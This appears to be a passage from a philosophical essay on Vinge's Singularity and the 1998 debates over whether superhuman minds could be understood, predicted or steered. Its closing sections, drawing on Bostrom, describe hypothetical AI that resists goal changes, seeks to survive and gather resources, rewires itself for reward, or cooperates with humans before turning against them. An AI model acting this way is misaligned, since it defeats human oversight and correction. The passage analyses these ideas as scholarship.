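By 1998 several people had noticed that those arguing about the Singularity often meant different things by it. Sandberg distinguished three versions, which Broderick quoted in his commentary. In the "Transcension", people turn into something completely different and unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is the moment when progress is fastest, before it begins to slow. The "Wall" or "Prediction Horizon" is the date after which we can't predict or understand much of what happens. Vinge answered that the Wall was part of what he had meant.

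Bostrom divided the subject by its claims. "Verticality" is an extremely steep rise in the speed of technological progress, "Superintelligence" is the creation of minds beyond the human, and "Unpredictability" is the claim that knowledge of what follows cannot be had. Nine years later Yudkowsky sorted the advocates into schools. The three lists match roughly:

| What the claim is about | Sandberg | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
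|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Inflexion Point | Verticality | Accelerating Change |
| Minds beyond the human | Transcension | Superintelligence | Intelligence Explosion |
| Failure of foresight | Prediction Horizon | Unpredictability | Event Horizon |

The match is loosest in the middle row. Sandberg's Transcension already includes unknowability, and an intelligence explosion is one way of producing superhuman minds, while Bostrom's label covers such minds however they arise. Sandberg's later survey lists nine meanings of "singularity", but its main groups are still acceleration, the prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. The survey credits Bostrom with noticing these groups first.

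Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a machine makes only bricks and copies of itself, and the number of machines doubles every week. Output rises about a millionfold in twenty weeks. That growth is very steep, but it involves no mind and can be forecast with simple arithmetic.

Damien Sullivan gave examples of the other two in the list debate. He argued that large firms are already superintelligent in a sense. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet a company builds them, and its human chief executive bases decisions on far more prior work than one person could keep in mind. If a firm counts as a mind (many people would say it doesn't), superhuman intelligence has existed for a long time alongside fairly ordinary growth and ordinary forecasting. Sullivan also imagined humans dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities".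 A novelist could no longer write about them, though an economist might record only a modest rise in national income.

Bostrom asked what we should say if progress went vertical and superintelligence arrived but the result proved predictable. We could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called the question purely verbal but still worth settling. Vinge's replies more or less settle it, since he considered the creation of superhuman intelligence central and called verticality "just a plausible side effect". He also took seriously a "very gentle" transition in which society and its machines grow into one larger organism, and recalled that someone in a conference audience in 1982 had said this version happened centuries ago.

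Vinge kept only the milder version of unpredictability, and said that the form of the world afterwards was "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson, who had hoped for a more precise claim to criticise, replied "O.K. Uncle." It now seemed to him that Vinge meant only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

Yudkowsky's version is the most useful for judging arguments, because he gave each of the three schools a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of the Event Horizon is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind, which is close to the weak unknowability that Vinge ended up with in 1998. Its strong claim is that the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. The strong form of Accelerating Change holds that technology follows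 smooth curves, so that we can date its milestones with fair precision. Anyone who extends such a curve to 2099 is denying that superhuman minds make prediction impossible. The strong form of the Intelligence Explosion also conflicts with that claim, because it predicts that minds will improve rapidly until they approach physical limits.

### The word in recent use

The sense of "singularity" that spread most widely was about speed. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 *Analog* story in which a character credits Vinge with the idea of a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. The dictionary's own definition mentions radical social change and machines that outpace human intelligence, but not foresight. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, The New Republic's review of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, describes his Singularity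 as hard to pin down by design, with a name stolen from "the spookiest frontiers of knowledge." AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, notes that people have used the word inconsistently and that alignment researchers no longer use it much.

Heads of AI companies still use the event horizon metaphor. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He meant that the process was under way and, by implication, that there was no going back. An event horizon does have that property, but Vinge's followers had borrowed a different one. Altman described a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and AI tools that were already helping to build better AI. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is Accelerating Change with some Intelligence Explosion.

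Altman gave rough dates for the next few advances and expected people in the 2030s still to love their families and swim in lakes. He did not claim that the future had become unforeseeable. He also remarked that the world so far was much less weird than one might have expected. That fits the physics quite well, since a traveller crossing the horizon of a large black hole notices nothing. But in Vinge's sense of "horizon", nobody could have known before crossing it what people's lives would be like afterwards.

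## Could humans understand a superhuman mind?

Vinge believed that any model able to describe a superhuman world would be too hard for human minds, and he supported this mostly with comparisons to animals. He used several, including dogs and chimpanzees, but his critics in 1998 concentrated on the goldfish. Hanson's comment, which appears in *Vinge's Singularity Concept* by Brin and colleagues, reduced the comparison to one line: "Posthumans are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish." As an argument it has three premises:

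1. Minds form a ladder, from less to more intelligent.
2. A mind cannot understand another that stands well above it.
3. Superhuman minds would stand about as far above us as we stand above goldfish.

If all three are true, we could not understand superhuman minds. But much depends on what "understand" means. It could mean following a mind's particular thoughts, knowing in general how it works and what it wants, or knowing what it is like to be that mind. A goldfish can do none of these with a human mind. Bostrom conceded only that we might not know what it is like to be a superhuman mind. He wrote that if such minds filled the universe with pleasure, we might be unable to imagine how their "hyper-blissful experiences" felt. But he thought that ordinary humans might still know a good deal about how such minds think and behave, just as a colour-blind scientist can know a great deal about how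 colour vision works.

The evidence that no mind understands one far above it comes entirely from animals. No dog or chimpanzee understands a mortgage, but this may be because humans are too far above them or because they lack a particular ability that humans have, such as language. If the distance explains their failure, we should expect to fail with a mind far above ours, but we might understand such a mind if animals fail only because they lack that ability.

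### Hanson's threshold

In reply to the goldfish argument, Hanson doubted that minds can be ranked on a single scale, since the sciences that study them treat intelligence as having many dimensions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, criticises the usual scale for machines, which runs from narrow AI, good at a fixed set of tasks, through general AI to a superintelligence better than people at practically everything. Real systems fit this scale badly, because one program can be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another.

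This point has limited force against Vinge, because a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work is above us however one weighs the dimensions of intelligence. Hanson argued that we could understand such a mind anyway, and he based his argument on language.

Hanson thought that general language was arguably the most important recent step in evolution, and that it may have grown out of the need to keep track of who said and thought what in a large tribe. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems and much more restricted ones. General systems can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Animals have impressive particular skills but can barely abstract from their experience or communicate it. Hanson therefore argued that whether one mind can understand the general nature of another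 depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. Goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans can and also have sciences of mind.

Hanson allowed that the best account of the most capable new minds might need concepts that nobody has yet. He saw little reason to think that we couldn't develop those concepts ourselves or have them explained to us, and he pointed to how much people had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious work. Quantum computing is a fair example of a strange subject that people managed to learn, but humans invented its theory, so it doesn't show whether humans could learn ideas that they could never have invented.

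Another of his examples is weaker. He claimed that "some really stupid computer intelligences" could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail, and he mentioned CYC, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts as logical statements. CYC could store a statement about grief and derive other statements from it, but few people would say that it understood grief. If this counts as understanding, humans can surely understand superhuman minds, but Vinge could accept such limited understanding without giving up his claim.

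Hanson also argued that humanity as a whole can understand more than any individual can. Groups already understand things that no member does, and they run systems too complex for one person to manage. He thought the typical individual of a future society might even be simpler than a human, in which case humans would understand that society better than most of its members.

### Universality and its price

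Hanson's threshold resembles an idea in mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following the program's instructions. In a message headed *Re: The Singularity*, Sullivan (1998) concluded that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." People who expect thinking machines already assume that computation is enough for thought. Sullivan argued that they can't also claim the machine will become something we are intrinsically unable to understand, because this would require something beyond universal computation. He found that combination "slightly incoherent", though he wasn't sure he could prove it inconsistent.

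David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, made a broader argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He observed that systems often become universal in a single jump. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. He thought humans made such a jump when they became able to create explanations, and he called people "universal explainers". On his view, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, which we can add with computers, so a human can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. Deutsch compared the belief that some explanations are beyond us to belief in the supernatural. If part of the world lies beyond every explanation we could grasp, he argued, we have no grounds for any claim about what happens there, including the claim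 that superhuman minds rather than gods are at work.

The step from computing to explaining is doubtful. Turing defined computation exactly, so he could prove that one machine can carry out any computation. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation, and nobody has proved that a mind able to grasp some explanations can grasp them all.

Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Philosophers still argue about whether the man and the book together understand Chinese, but almost everyone agrees that the man alone does not. Similarly, someone who simulated a superhuman mind with pencil and paper would not understand its thoughts just by carrying out the steps.

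At one step per second, she would also need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps per second. Eight billion people working together without a mistake would need about 35 hours, and none of them would know what the machine had been thinking about. In his 1998 replies, Vinge said he could imagine living for ten thousand years, but that to live for a million he would have to become "something greater". If he was right, anyone who lived long enough to finish the simulation alone would no longer be an ordinary human.

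A defender of Deutsch can answer that people understand a steam engine without tracking its molecules, by using ideas like pressure and heat that leave out nearly all the detail. This seems to me the best reply to the arithmetic, but it changes the question to whether a superhuman mind's thinking has an accurate summary that is short enough for a human. We can't tell from universality whether such a summary exists.

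Sullivan accepted part of this. He thought that people could work out even the details of a bigger and faster mind given enough time, but that the mind might have changed by the time they finished. He compared this to using an 8086, a computer chip from 1978, to break codes that a far more advanced chip makes and changes every day. "It would still be understanding", he wrote. That is enough for a philosopher, but an explanation that comes after the event doesn't help a forecaster.

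He was answering Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, who had trouble believing in a superintelligence he could understand. Leitl reasoned that if he could understand it, either it wouldn't be a superintelligence or he would be its peer. But thousands of students understand general relativity every year without becoming Einstein's peers, because learning a theory is much easier than finding one.

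The British philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some truths may be beyond human understanding, however well they are taught. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that theory. A monkey's mind is closed to the theory of electrons, and more time would not help. McGinn thought that human minds are probably closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, though he believed that such an explanation exists and involves nothing miraculous. If he was right, Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural fails, because a fact can be natural and still be beyond what one species' brain can understand.

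Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, whereas we do understand the questions that supposedly defeat us. This difference doesn't show that we can ask every question, because we wouldn't notice the ones that never occurred to us. We also couldn't distinguish a truth we were unable to grasp from a very hard problem. Better evidence would come from someone who knew the answer and tried to teach it to us.

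### Insects and firms

Nobody could run that test in 1998, but participants in the debate gave two examples of something that already copes with a system it cannot understand.

The first was from Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, who considered the comparison of humans with insects. Insects probably have no understanding, so we can learn little from their failure to understand humans about a creature that does understand things. Finney suggested looking instead at the model of the world built into insects' behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including people, some of whom want to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived in close association with humans. None of these insects can predict much about us, but each copes with the aspects of us that matter to it. Finney concluded that even if we were like ants compared with superhuman minds,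 we might predict some aspects of their behaviour.

However, the insects did not reason their way to this behaviour. Natural selection fitted it to the world over many generations by eliminating the lines whose behaviour failed. People would have no such history when they met superhuman minds. Finney also chose insects that survived. The Xerces blue butterfly died out in the early 1940s as San Francisco built over the sand dunes where it lived, and avoiding large animals did not help it.

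The screwworm fly is a more instructive case because humans set out to get rid of it. From the 1950s, American scientists released enormous numbers of male flies sterilised with radiation. Wild females, which usually mate only once, mated with them and laid eggs that never hatched. By the 1980s the fly had disappeared from the United States. Its inborn model of a mate had been reliable until humans, who are much more intelligent, had a reason to exploit it.

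Finney's comparison with insects is somewhat reassuring if superhuman minds mostly ignore us, but much less so if they take an interest in us. In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge raised the stranger possibility that people might not recognise a superhuman mind as an intelligence, and might take it for "just another force of nature".

Sullivan's example of firms and markets, which make things that no employee fully understands, is more encouraging. He compared the Western economy with the Great Link in *Star Trek*, an ocean of shape-shifting beings who freely exchange thoughts and can form whatever structure a task requires. People in a market do something similar with language, writing and prices. The effort to reach the Moon emerged from the market when enough people agreed to contribute, and ended when they would no longer support it. The war machine of the 1940s formed and broke up in much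 the same way. The people involved were ordinary, and Sullivan attributed their achievements to organisation, which depended on mass literacy, reliable contracts, secure property and working prices. He expected direct links between brains to revolutionise individual life but, above that level, to do little more than make such organisation more efficient.

Firms show that people can work inside something that none of them could grasp whole and still understand it fairly well. But no single engineer can understand a whole Boeing 747 because it has too many parts, each of which some engineer understands. A strongly superhuman mind, as Vinge imagined it, would have single ideas that no human could grasp, and sharing the work among more people would not help with those. Most of what happens inside a firm is also in a form that humans can read, because employees must pass ideas to one another in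 words, numbers or drawings, but the workings of a machine mind need not be.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Lisa Schut and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became much stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and no human games, so whatever ideas it has did not come from people, unlike the theory of quantum computers.

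To find those ideas, the researchers examined AlphaZero's neural network, which turns each position into a long list of numbers. They searched these numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse lines it had considered, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it was both teachable and novel. To test whether it was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions. They counted a concept as novel if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of strong human players.

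Four top grandmasters then each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated several concepts, studied the continuations AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the new positions than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

These numbers come from a very small experiment. Each grandmaster saw only about a dozen positions at each stage, so the smallest improvement was one extra puzzle solved. There was no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain may come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters also saw only AlphaZero's moves, with no explanation in words, so they may have found the right moves for their own reasons and improved without learning AlphaZero's idea.

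The filter for teachability matters more for Vinge's claim, because by discarding concepts that a weaker program could not learn, the researchers probably also discarded many that humans could not learn. Their experiment therefore can't show that AlphaZero has no ideas beyond human reach. The grandmasters did learn a few of its ideas in a short time, which is some evidence that a machine's ideas are not all incomprehensible to our best experts just because it is far better than us at something and developed them without our help. But AlphaZero is superhuman only at board games, and people completely understand the rules and purpose of chess. A general superhuman mind might have ideas about things for which we have no rules.

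### Following a proof

Mathematics is less confined than chess, and machines can now write proofs. In July 2024 AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms by explicit rules.

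A human can follow any proof in Lean, in the sense that she can check any step she chooses. Similarly, a person can carry out any computation step by step, but in both cases completing every step may take longer than a lifetime. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that however you colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue, some Pythagorean triple will have a single colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, like 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. At 2,000 characters to a page and one page a minute, it would take about 190,000 years to read.

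Yet mathematicians know how the computer worked through the enormous number of cases in that proof. A proof can therefore be far too long to read without containing any idea that humans couldn't understand. It also seems possible for a proof to be short enough to check in an afternoon and still leave every reader wondering why it works.

The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, not only that it is. Someone who understands a proof can usually explain its main idea to a colleague, tell which assumptions matter and use the method on another problem. Suppose a machine proves a theorem that no human had been able to prove. If mathematicians can learn to do all this with its proof, Hanson's case is stronger, because they have absorbed a machine's discovery in a field much less restricted than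 chess. Vinge's case is stronger if, after years of study, they can still only cite the theorem on the authority of the program that checked the proof.

AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs can't show whether humans could understand a superhuman mind. The contest's organisers already had human solutions to every problem, so none required an idea beyond human reach. Checking the proofs also depends partly on people. A formal proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, and people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, so a person must still confirm that each translation matches the original problem.

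### What Vinge gave up

In 1998 Vinge took Hanson to be arguing that any creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels in some general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted, "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this." His intuition was that the claim was wrong, and he gave several points to support that intuition. But he apologised that some of them assumed what superhuman minds would be like, in particular that they would resemble distributed computer systems.

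Vinge continued to support the strong claim as an intuition, but he defended only the mild one, which he called "still very credible". The mild claim does not depend on comparing us to goldfish trying to understand a human. No one would say that a goldfish can partly understand a human, but a mind could be harder to understand than anything before it and still be partly understandable to us.

This mostly satisfied Hanson. In a message to the list on 7 September, he accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word." Hanson also granted that more advanced technologies might allow "styles of cognition" radically different from ours, then moved on to timing.

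Vinge also conceded that, over the previous five or ten years, he had come to find a more "level-headed view of superhumanity" increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small fraction of the whole, and we rely on the rest for many things, including much of our creativity. A superhuman mind might extend this arrangement. Vinge borrowed Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of many simple agents and imagined a far more complicated society, with an agent at the top that made the decisions. That agent might be no deeper than a human, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because the agents below it were coordinating vast amounts of information.

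Vinge found such a creature "fairly imaginable", and people could probably hold an ordinary conversation with it. But the self-aware part of our own minds often can't explain where an intuition came from, and the creature's might be no better at it. If somebody asked why it had chosen a plan, it might honestly say that it just knew, as Norman the chimpanzee would have said about the Soviet spies.

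## Can a future be steered if it cannot be foreseen?

People can predict things they don't understand. Babylonian astronomers used long records to predict eclipses of the Moon without knowing what caused them. So even if nobody could follow a superhuman mind's thoughts, people might still foresee some of what it would do, and that might be enough to influence how such minds come about.

### What counts as a prediction

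In his 1998 commentary, Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and asked what that meant. Since few predictions are certain, he suggested that we can predict something if we think some possible futures are more likely than others. His example was the 1996 American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Nobody could be sure of the result beforehand, but the available information made a Clinton victory very likely, so the election was partly predictable.

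By this standard, strong unknowability is an extreme position. Someone who holds it must have no reason to think one answer more likely than another on any question about the world after superhuman minds. That includes whether such minds would use energy and whether the Earth would still orbit the Sun. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions. He argued that they could at least exclude some possibilities, for instance by using the laws of physics.

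A future can also be unpredictable in detail but predictable in outline. Suppose you toss a fair coin 100 times. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences, all equally likely, so you can't predict which one you'll get. But you can be about 99.8% sure that the number of heads will be between 35 and 65, because the great majority of sequences have roughly as many heads as tails.

This confidence comes from knowing that the coin is fair. Suppose instead that you know nothing about the coin and treat every total from 0 to 100 heads as equally likely. The chance of a total between 35 and 65 falls to about 31%. But the sequences are no longer equally likely. The sequence of 100 heads now has a probability of 1 in 101, while the roughly 10²⁹ sequences with exactly 50 heads share a probability of 1 in 101. So you can't treat all totals and all sequences as equally likely at once. If strong unknowability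 means assigning equal probabilities to the answers to every question, nobody can consistently believe it.

A defender of Vinge could consistently refuse to assign any probabilities, though this is difficult to keep up when one has to make a decision. He could also object that Nielsen set the bar too low, since a probability of 51% instead of 50% would count as a prediction. This seems fair, because strong unknowability denies only *useful* knowledge. A prediction counts against it only if it can affect what people should do.

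Nielsen also doubted that superhuman minds would take over everything people care about. Very intelligent people don't always seek power. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both be called the Earth's dominant species because they dominate different things. If superhuman minds wanted something that people don't use, the parts of human life they left alone would remain about as predictable as before. Vinge agreed that humans and superhumans might coexist. He suggested that superhumans might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck in our territory.

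### The avalanche

Bostrom called the strong claim Unpredictability and raised a practical objection to it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to create superhuman minds in a desirable way, since they could not anticipate the consequences of anything they did now.

To steer the future, people need to know something about the difference a choice makes, but they can know this while being very unsure of the outcome. Suppose a government can fund either machine intelligence or better links between brains and computers, and cares only about whether the world is good afterwards. If it has no reason to think either programme more likely to turn out well, it may as well fund the cheaper one. But if it thinks the brain links would raise the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points, it has a reason to choose them, even if it thinks that chance could be anywhere from 10% to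 90%.

Bostrom's objection doesn't refute the strong claim, because a claim can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. People who accept the strong claim also still have one reason to act. It covers only the time after superhuman minds arrive, so they could try to postpone that arrival if they value the present world. But they can't consistently recommend a way of creating such minds for the sake of what comes later.

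Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but he added that "we are the initiators". Small things trigger even the largest avalanche, he wrote, and people are free to set the initial conditions so that events happen in ways "less inimical than others". He immediately qualified this by saying that, as with avalanches, the right nudge might not be clear.

The freedom to set initial conditions is compatible with strong unknowability. A skier who crosses an unstable slope may determine where the snow goes without having any idea what she is about to do, but she is not steering it. Avalanche crews do steer, within limits, by closing the road and using explosives to set off a small slide before a big one can build up. They can't say where any particular lump of snow will stop, but they know that snow slides downhill, and people have watched many avalanches. Vinge had no earlier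 Singularities to learn from, so his avalanche comparison gives more support to the idea that people will have influence than to the idea that they will know how to use it.

Vinge still compared the routes to superhuman intelligence. He wanted more work on "intelligence amplification", which means improving people with computers and networks instead of building separate machine minds. His suggestions included letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments and designing computer networks that made a group of people more effective than its members. He had hoped to find this route clearly safer, but he was sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. Amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to see competition as deadly, while a mind built from scratch might be much gentler.

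Vinge was reasoning here about which sort of superhuman mind would treat others better, but if strong unknowability holds, no one can know this. He was less hesitant in 1998, when he wrote that a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one. He thought one of the few really deadly developments would be a sudden takeoff during an arms race, with two states each convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence would win, and both taking very big chances in the final hours.

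His practical advice therefore contradicts "completely unknowable" but is consistent with weak unknowability, the milder claim he defended in 1998. On that view, some guesses about the right nudge can be better than others, even if all of them are rather poor.

### "The Will of God"

Sandberg worried about how the strong claim affected the people discussing it. In a passage that Broderick quoted in 1998, he complained that many discussions ended with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity. He wrote that this stopped all further inquiry, just as religious believers stop it by saying "It is the Will of God". He also thought that seeing the Singularity as destiny made many people feel helpless.

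Hanson repeated the comparison in his own commentary and called Vinge's word "unknowable" a "mental block" that kept many intelligent people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. He said many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for even considering such analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. A year later, Brand worried that if people treat whatever may happen a few decades from now as unknowable, haste becomes a virtue, and conduct they might once have called reckless becomes "swift and decisive action". He wanted people to give early warning and begin building in correctives.

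Sandberg, Hanson and Brand offered little evidence for these effects beyond their own impressions. A claim can also be a good reason to stop inquiry. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining perpetual-motion machines and attempts to square the circle, which saved its members much time. But Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, whereas Vinge supported his claim only with analogies and intuitions. Before the debate with Vinge began, Bostrom (1997) had argued in *Predictions from Philosophy?* that the thesis that we can't know anything about superhuman minds is itself a philosophical claim that needs an argument. Meanwhile, he wrote, people would base very consequential decisions on guesses about the subject, whether or not they recognised it, so they might as well try to improve the guesses.

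Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans, despite his intuition that they were unknowable, because it was fun and, if the change was slow, "a matter of life and death". He presumably meant that a slow change would give people time to use what they had worked out. But thinking ahead seems even more important if the change is fast, because nobody could correct a mistake once the change had begun. If Vinge was right that the initial conditions matter, people would then have to choose them well the first time.

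Vinge preferred to speculate by writing several scenarios and comparing them, which he thought could show people what symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. In one scenario, superhuman machines never appear because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of that power adds the same amount. Vinge jokingly called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He would bet on that scenario if engineers kept designing big systems by deterministic methods and the systems kept failing. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for their largest systems, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. These symptoms would help people judge whether superhuman minds were coming, but not what such minds would do.

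Vinge also wrote about what superhuman minds might do, in a short 1996 essay that he attached to his replies and described, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability". People fear the world after the Singularity, he wrote, because they reason from how humans treat animals. He thought bacteria and business corporations were better models. Bacteria exchange genes across very different types, so even the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions, and a company's knowledge can outlive the company. Vinge imagined that the merging and dividing minds of his 1993 essay would compete in the same way, with little death. The picture may be wrong, but he gave reasons for preferring it to the comparison with animals, which suggests he did not think inquiry should stop.

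### Predicting the world from its makers' values

Bostrom went further than saying that prediction might be possible and proposed a method. Bostrom (1997), in *Attractors and Values*, a post to a mailing list, introduced what he called the track hypothesis, and he used it against Vinge in 1998. The argument runs as follows:

1. Better technology gives people more power to get what they want, and better understanding tells them more about the consequences of using it. The world will therefore increasingly match the desires of whoever has the power.
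2. People will also be able to change their desires to suit their deeper ones, such as a wish to want something else.
3. If the influential agents have only a few different values at the deepest level, there are only a few states in which the world is likely to settle. Bostrom called these states attractors.
4. If the routes to each attractor are fairly similar, a civilisation that starts on one is unlikely to leave it. It is then on a track.

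Bostrom illustrated this with a story he admitted was somewhat ludicrous. Suppose that every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, with roughly equal probability, and that the believers are so zealous and adaptable that they come to dominate the Earth. They then convert as much of the universe as they can into whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges spinning trillions of copies of a prayer to the god of A or the god of B. An observer could know beforehand that the universe would fill up with one of two kinds of centrifuge, but not which religion would win or when any given star system would get its centrifuge.

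In the 1998 version, the people who create superhuman minds take the place of the believers. Since humans will create these minds, or become them, humans should be able to influence what the minds value. The minds will then have the technology to arrange matter to suit those values. Bostrom suggested one could therefore argue that predicting the world after the Singularity only requires working out what values its creators will have. His 1997 list of candidate values included as much pleasure as possible, the deepest or most religious experiences, and the average of what present humans would want to want.

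If Bostrom was right, more powerful technology makes it easier to predict the world from the wishes of those who control it. Bad weather can ruin the harvest a farmer wants, but a grower with a heated greenhouse gets more or less the tomatoes she wanted. Vinge expected foresight to fail when superhuman minds took control, whereas Bostrom expected their control to remove many of the accidents that make history hard to predict.

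The track hypothesis also shows that people can foresee a future without being able to steer it. Bostrom noted that if every civilisation we could turn ours into had the same long-term fate, we could not change that fate, however well we could predict it. Steering requires at least two tracks and some influence over which one the world takes. Whether we can steer also depends on who "we" are. Bostrom observed that all living humans together could easily create a society without crime, but you and I can't.

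Several parts of the argument are doubtful. Bostrom did not show that the influential agents will have only a few deepest values, and most people could not say what theirs are. It is also unclear who the influential agents will be. If several superhuman minds with different values compete or bargain, the result may be a compromise that none of them wanted, although Bostrom suspected that there would not be several independent competitors. His list also included involuntary annihilation, which is a possible outcome but not something anyone values.

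Another weakness is that the creators may give the mind a value they did not intend. Bostrom allowed for this in 1998 but said it would take "a serious mistake". He had already described how easily one could happen. In his example, a superhuman mind fully understands and controls its own workings, and its makers reward it with pleasure for solving a physics problem. It realises that it can get the pleasure directly by rewiring itself, and loses interest in physics. Bostrom concluded that such a mind needs a goal in the outside world, such as the solution itself. He was predicting the behaviour of a mind far more capable than ours by reasoning about its goal, without following its thoughts. But the makers in his example specified something other than what they wanted, so a prediction based on their wishes would be wrong.

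Even a correctly specified value may not tell us much about the world that serves it best. Bostrom asked what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible. The answer depends on which physical processes produce pleasure and on whether a given amount of matter produces more of it as one enormous mind or as a trillion small ones, and nobody knows either. Someone who correctly predicted that pleasure would be the dominant value could therefore still be unable to describe the resulting universe.

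### Bostrom's three grounds

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a more careful account of what people could predict. He began with his orthogonality thesis, which seems to make prediction harder. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. A superhuman mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island, so we can't assume that it will want the things we associate with wisdom, such as knowledge or kindness. Bostrom argued that we may still be able to predict its behaviour in three ways, even if parts of its thinking are opaque to us.

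If a mind's designers succeed in giving it a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will be more resourceful the more intelligent it is. This is close to the track hypothesis, which also depends on the designers succeeding. Bostrom had become more cautious about whether they would. He stressed that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that giving a mind a goal that respects humans would be easy in practice, and thought it would probably be easier to build one that valued nothing except calculating the digits of pi.

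We can also use inheritance to predict a superhuman mind's motives. If engineers copy a human brain into a computer in enough detail, the copy may have the original person's motives, and may keep some of them even after improvements make it superhuman. But the copying or the later improvements could corrupt those motives. Vinge described a further difficulty in 1993, when he wondered what "fellow-feeling" a mind that had grown great enough could have with the soul it once was.

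Finally, we can predict some of what an agent will do from its instrumental reasons, which are reasons to want something because it helps with something else. Some things help with nearly every goal, so Bostrom expected agents with very different final goals to pursue them. An agent that wants to achieve something in the future usually has a reason to survive until then and to stop anyone from changing its goal. It also has reasons to become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

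Predicting on this ground requires almost no knowledge of the mind's final goal. It is also more reliable for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. But Bostrom listed many exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, and one competing with equally powerful rivals might find that they had already taken all the resources.

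Bostrom wrote that people could predict that a superhuman mind would pursue instrumental aims but not which actions it would take, since it might find clever plans that would never occur to us. Alignment researchers later named this combination Vingean uncertainty. A commentary published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, accordingly said that such aims make superhuman behaviour only "slightly more predictable".

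Instrumental reasons are also less useful for steering than design or inheritance. If minds with nearly every goal would gather resources, that fact does not help people choose between those goals. It does suggest that a carelessly chosen goal could be dangerous, and that good behaviour may be poor evidence of a good goal. Bostrom's pi calculator might cooperate with humans while that produced more digits, then act against them once it expected to get more without them. People who want a particular future would still have to rely on design or inheritance, the two grounds that a mistake can undermine.

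### Popper's argument from future knowledge

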